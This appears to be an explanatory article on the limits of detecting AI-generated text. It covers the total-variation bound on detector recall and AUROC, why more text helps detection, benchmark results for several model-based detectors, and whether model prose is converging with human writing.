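The leading models recognise only 81% to 83% of AI-edited texts. Light edits in particular seem hard to detect. In the test on new stories, a model had written a quarter of the texts from human originals. Even if all of Opus's errors had been on these, it would still have recognised about 95% of them. A full rewrite replaces most of the wording, while the lightest edits change only about 2% of it.

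Some of these "errors" are reasonable classifications. If a model changes 15 words of a human-written 750-word essay, the label "human" is correct for nearly all of the wording. Better detectors could identify more of the lightly edited texts, but some edits are undetectable because the writer could easily have made the same change.

A model's ideas can be detectable even when a person wrote the text. In the 50 stories that people wrote from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a model 98% of the time, compared with 62% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rewording a model's text by hand doesn't remove all trace of the model. A school or publisher may not object to borrowed ideas, however.

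### The limit on every detector

The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues is about the best detector that anyone could ever build. Such a detector would know how often people, and how often the model, produce every possible text. How well it can do depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |m(s)-h(s)|$$

Here *h*(*s*) is the probability that a human text is exactly *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the same probability for a machine text. TV is 0 if *h*(*s*) and *m*(*s*) are equal for every text, and 1 if people and the model never produce the same text.

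Suppose the only texts are three greetings:

| | "Hi" | "Hello" | "Greetings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so TV is 0.1. The best a detector can do is flag "Greetings", which catches 30% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. The gap between these rates is 10 percentage points, the same as TV. No other rule gives a larger gap, because for any detector and any threshold,

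$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \text{TV}$$

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive this from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. At a false-positive rate *f*, recall can be at most *f* + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under the curve of these maximum values is the limit on AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(f+\text{TV},\,1)\,df = \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

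This is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595 for a TV of 0.1, and 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995 for a TV of 0.9.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a detector used to check for plagiarism needs a recall above 90% and a false positive rate below 1%. This is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is greater than 0.89.

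Even an ideal detector may not reach the AUROC limit. For the three greetings, the best possible AUROC is 0.565, below the limit of 0.595. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the limit as attainable, but reaching it requires the largest possible gap between recall and the false positive rate at every threshold until recall is 100%. In general, a detector can reach that gap at only some thresholds.

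### Why more text makes detection easier

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that detection can still work when the TV is small, because a detector can often judge many samples from the same source. A single "Greetings" is weak evidence of who wrote it. In 300 greetings, however, we would expect a person to write "Greetings" about 60 times and the model about 90. The TV between two collections of 300 independent greetings is at least 0.9, so the best detector would identify the source at least 95% of the time.

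More generally, the TV between collections of *n* independent samples approaches 1 exponentially:

$$\text{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

*I* is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly evidence accumulates, and *o*(*n*) is a correction that grows more slowly than *n*. If *I* is greater than zero, enough samples will separate any two sources.

How many samples a detector needs depends on how the sources differ. If the differences are spread thinly over many texts, as with the greetings, the number grows with 1/TV², so halving TV requires four times as many samples, as in the formula for minimum text length. If instead one in ten of a model's texts contains something no person would write, and the rest are exactly like human texts, TV is again 0.1, but 44 of the model's texts are enough for a 99% chance of seeing at least one that no person would write.

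The sentences of a single text can serve as the samples, which is one reason long texts are easier to judge. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to sentences that depend on one another and find that detection requires more text when the dependence is stronger.

Their experiments support the idea that detection improves with more text, although some of the evidence is weak. On news and Wikipedia passages that later models had continued, the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors rose from around 0.5 for short excerpts to around 0.9 for longer ones. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else probably helped, such as the same passages appearing in both the training and test pairs.

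The team also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector. The estimate rose from 0.58 based on single words to 0.97 based on six-word runs. But it used only 500 human and 500 machine passages from each collection, and most six-word runs occur only once in so little text. If the estimate uses raw counts, two sets of human passages would also look almost completely different from each other.

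The argument for collecting more samples is weaker when they all come from one person, because a consistent feature of that person's style can cause the same error in every text. It also holds only if the samples are all human-written or all machine-generated, which isn't true for someone who uses a model occasionally.

### How far model prose is from human prose

Nobody can calculate TV for real writing, because nobody knows the probability of every possible essay. But recall minus the false-positive rate can't exceed TV, so the largest difference any detector achieves is a minimum for TV. Jabarian and Imas chose their thresholds to maximise this difference.

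On the benchmarks of Desai and colleagues, the minimum TV between clean English human texts and fully machine-generated texts is as follows:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Minimum TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | 0.967 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 0.973 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 0.985 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 0.988 |

If TV is 0.988, the theorem caps AUROC at 0.9999, so the limit has no practical effect on text of this kind. The documents average 751 words, and TV would be much smaller for single sentences. Some of the distance may also come from differences in subject, language or formatting between the human and machine texts.

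A poor detector, by contrast, doesn't show that TV is small. The readers in Clark and colleagues' 2021 study were guessing when they judged GPT-3's stories, but a better detector might have found differences they missed. Similarly, the estimates that seemed to show newer models getting closer to human writing may have fallen because the texts became more similar or because the measuring method was worse at finding the remaining differences.

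These minimums apply to models writing in their usual style, and deliberate disguise lowers detectors' scores.

### Are generators becoming more human?

A model can improve without writing more like a human, so improvement need not make detection fail. Pretraining pushes a model towards human text because it rewards accurate predictions of what people wrote. Developers then train the model further to give helpful answers that raters like, which doesn't require it to vary its style as much as people do. Chakraborty and colleagues also doubt that a model could match human writing exactly, because people write in so many different ways.

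Current models still have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts, and asked other models which company's model had written each text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Explanations from this detector and two others mention clues such as dry wit and spaces around dashes for Claude, hedged claims for GPT, and stock clichés for Gemini.

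This result also shows, without using any human texts, that the three companies' models can't all write like people. Fable recognised 99.3% of Claude's texts and never attributed an OpenAI text to Anthropic, so the TV distance between the two groups of texts is at least 0.993. Their distances from human writing must add up to at least that much, so at least one group must be more than 0.49 from human writing.

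Some models are becoming more similar. Fable, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Fable had recognised the maker of the two previous Kimi models in 77% and 93% of cases. Desai and colleagues think the newer models may have learned from Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. If many models share a style, detection gets easier, because a detector that can recognise one of them can recognise the others.

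Newer models may even be moving away from human writing in some respects. For example, Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that nine recent models overuse rare word combinations.

Language models can also become better detectors as they improve. Across 61 models in Desai and colleagues' timeline, the share of documents for which a model judged both wording and ideas correctly had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's general ability. Desai and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise machine text because they now see so much of it in training, and cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated.

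The timeline shows how successively newer detectors score on the same 860 documents, so it measures only progress in detection, not whether newer generators are easier to detect. To measure the effect of better generators, researchers would have to give successive models the same writing tasks and run one detector on all the results, then repeat the test after updating the detector. The 100 stories by Opus and Sol are a start, but they cover only one genre and two models.

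Human and machine writing could also converge if people pick up phrases from the machine text they read, which would reduce TV even if no model improved. Gemini 4 Carbon's false-positive rate was 0.01% on the clean benchmark texts, and it flagged 0.5% of the new articles that Pangram labelled human. A change in human style could explain the increase, but so could machine text that Pangram missed. Without records of how the new articles were written, detector results can't show which explanation is right.
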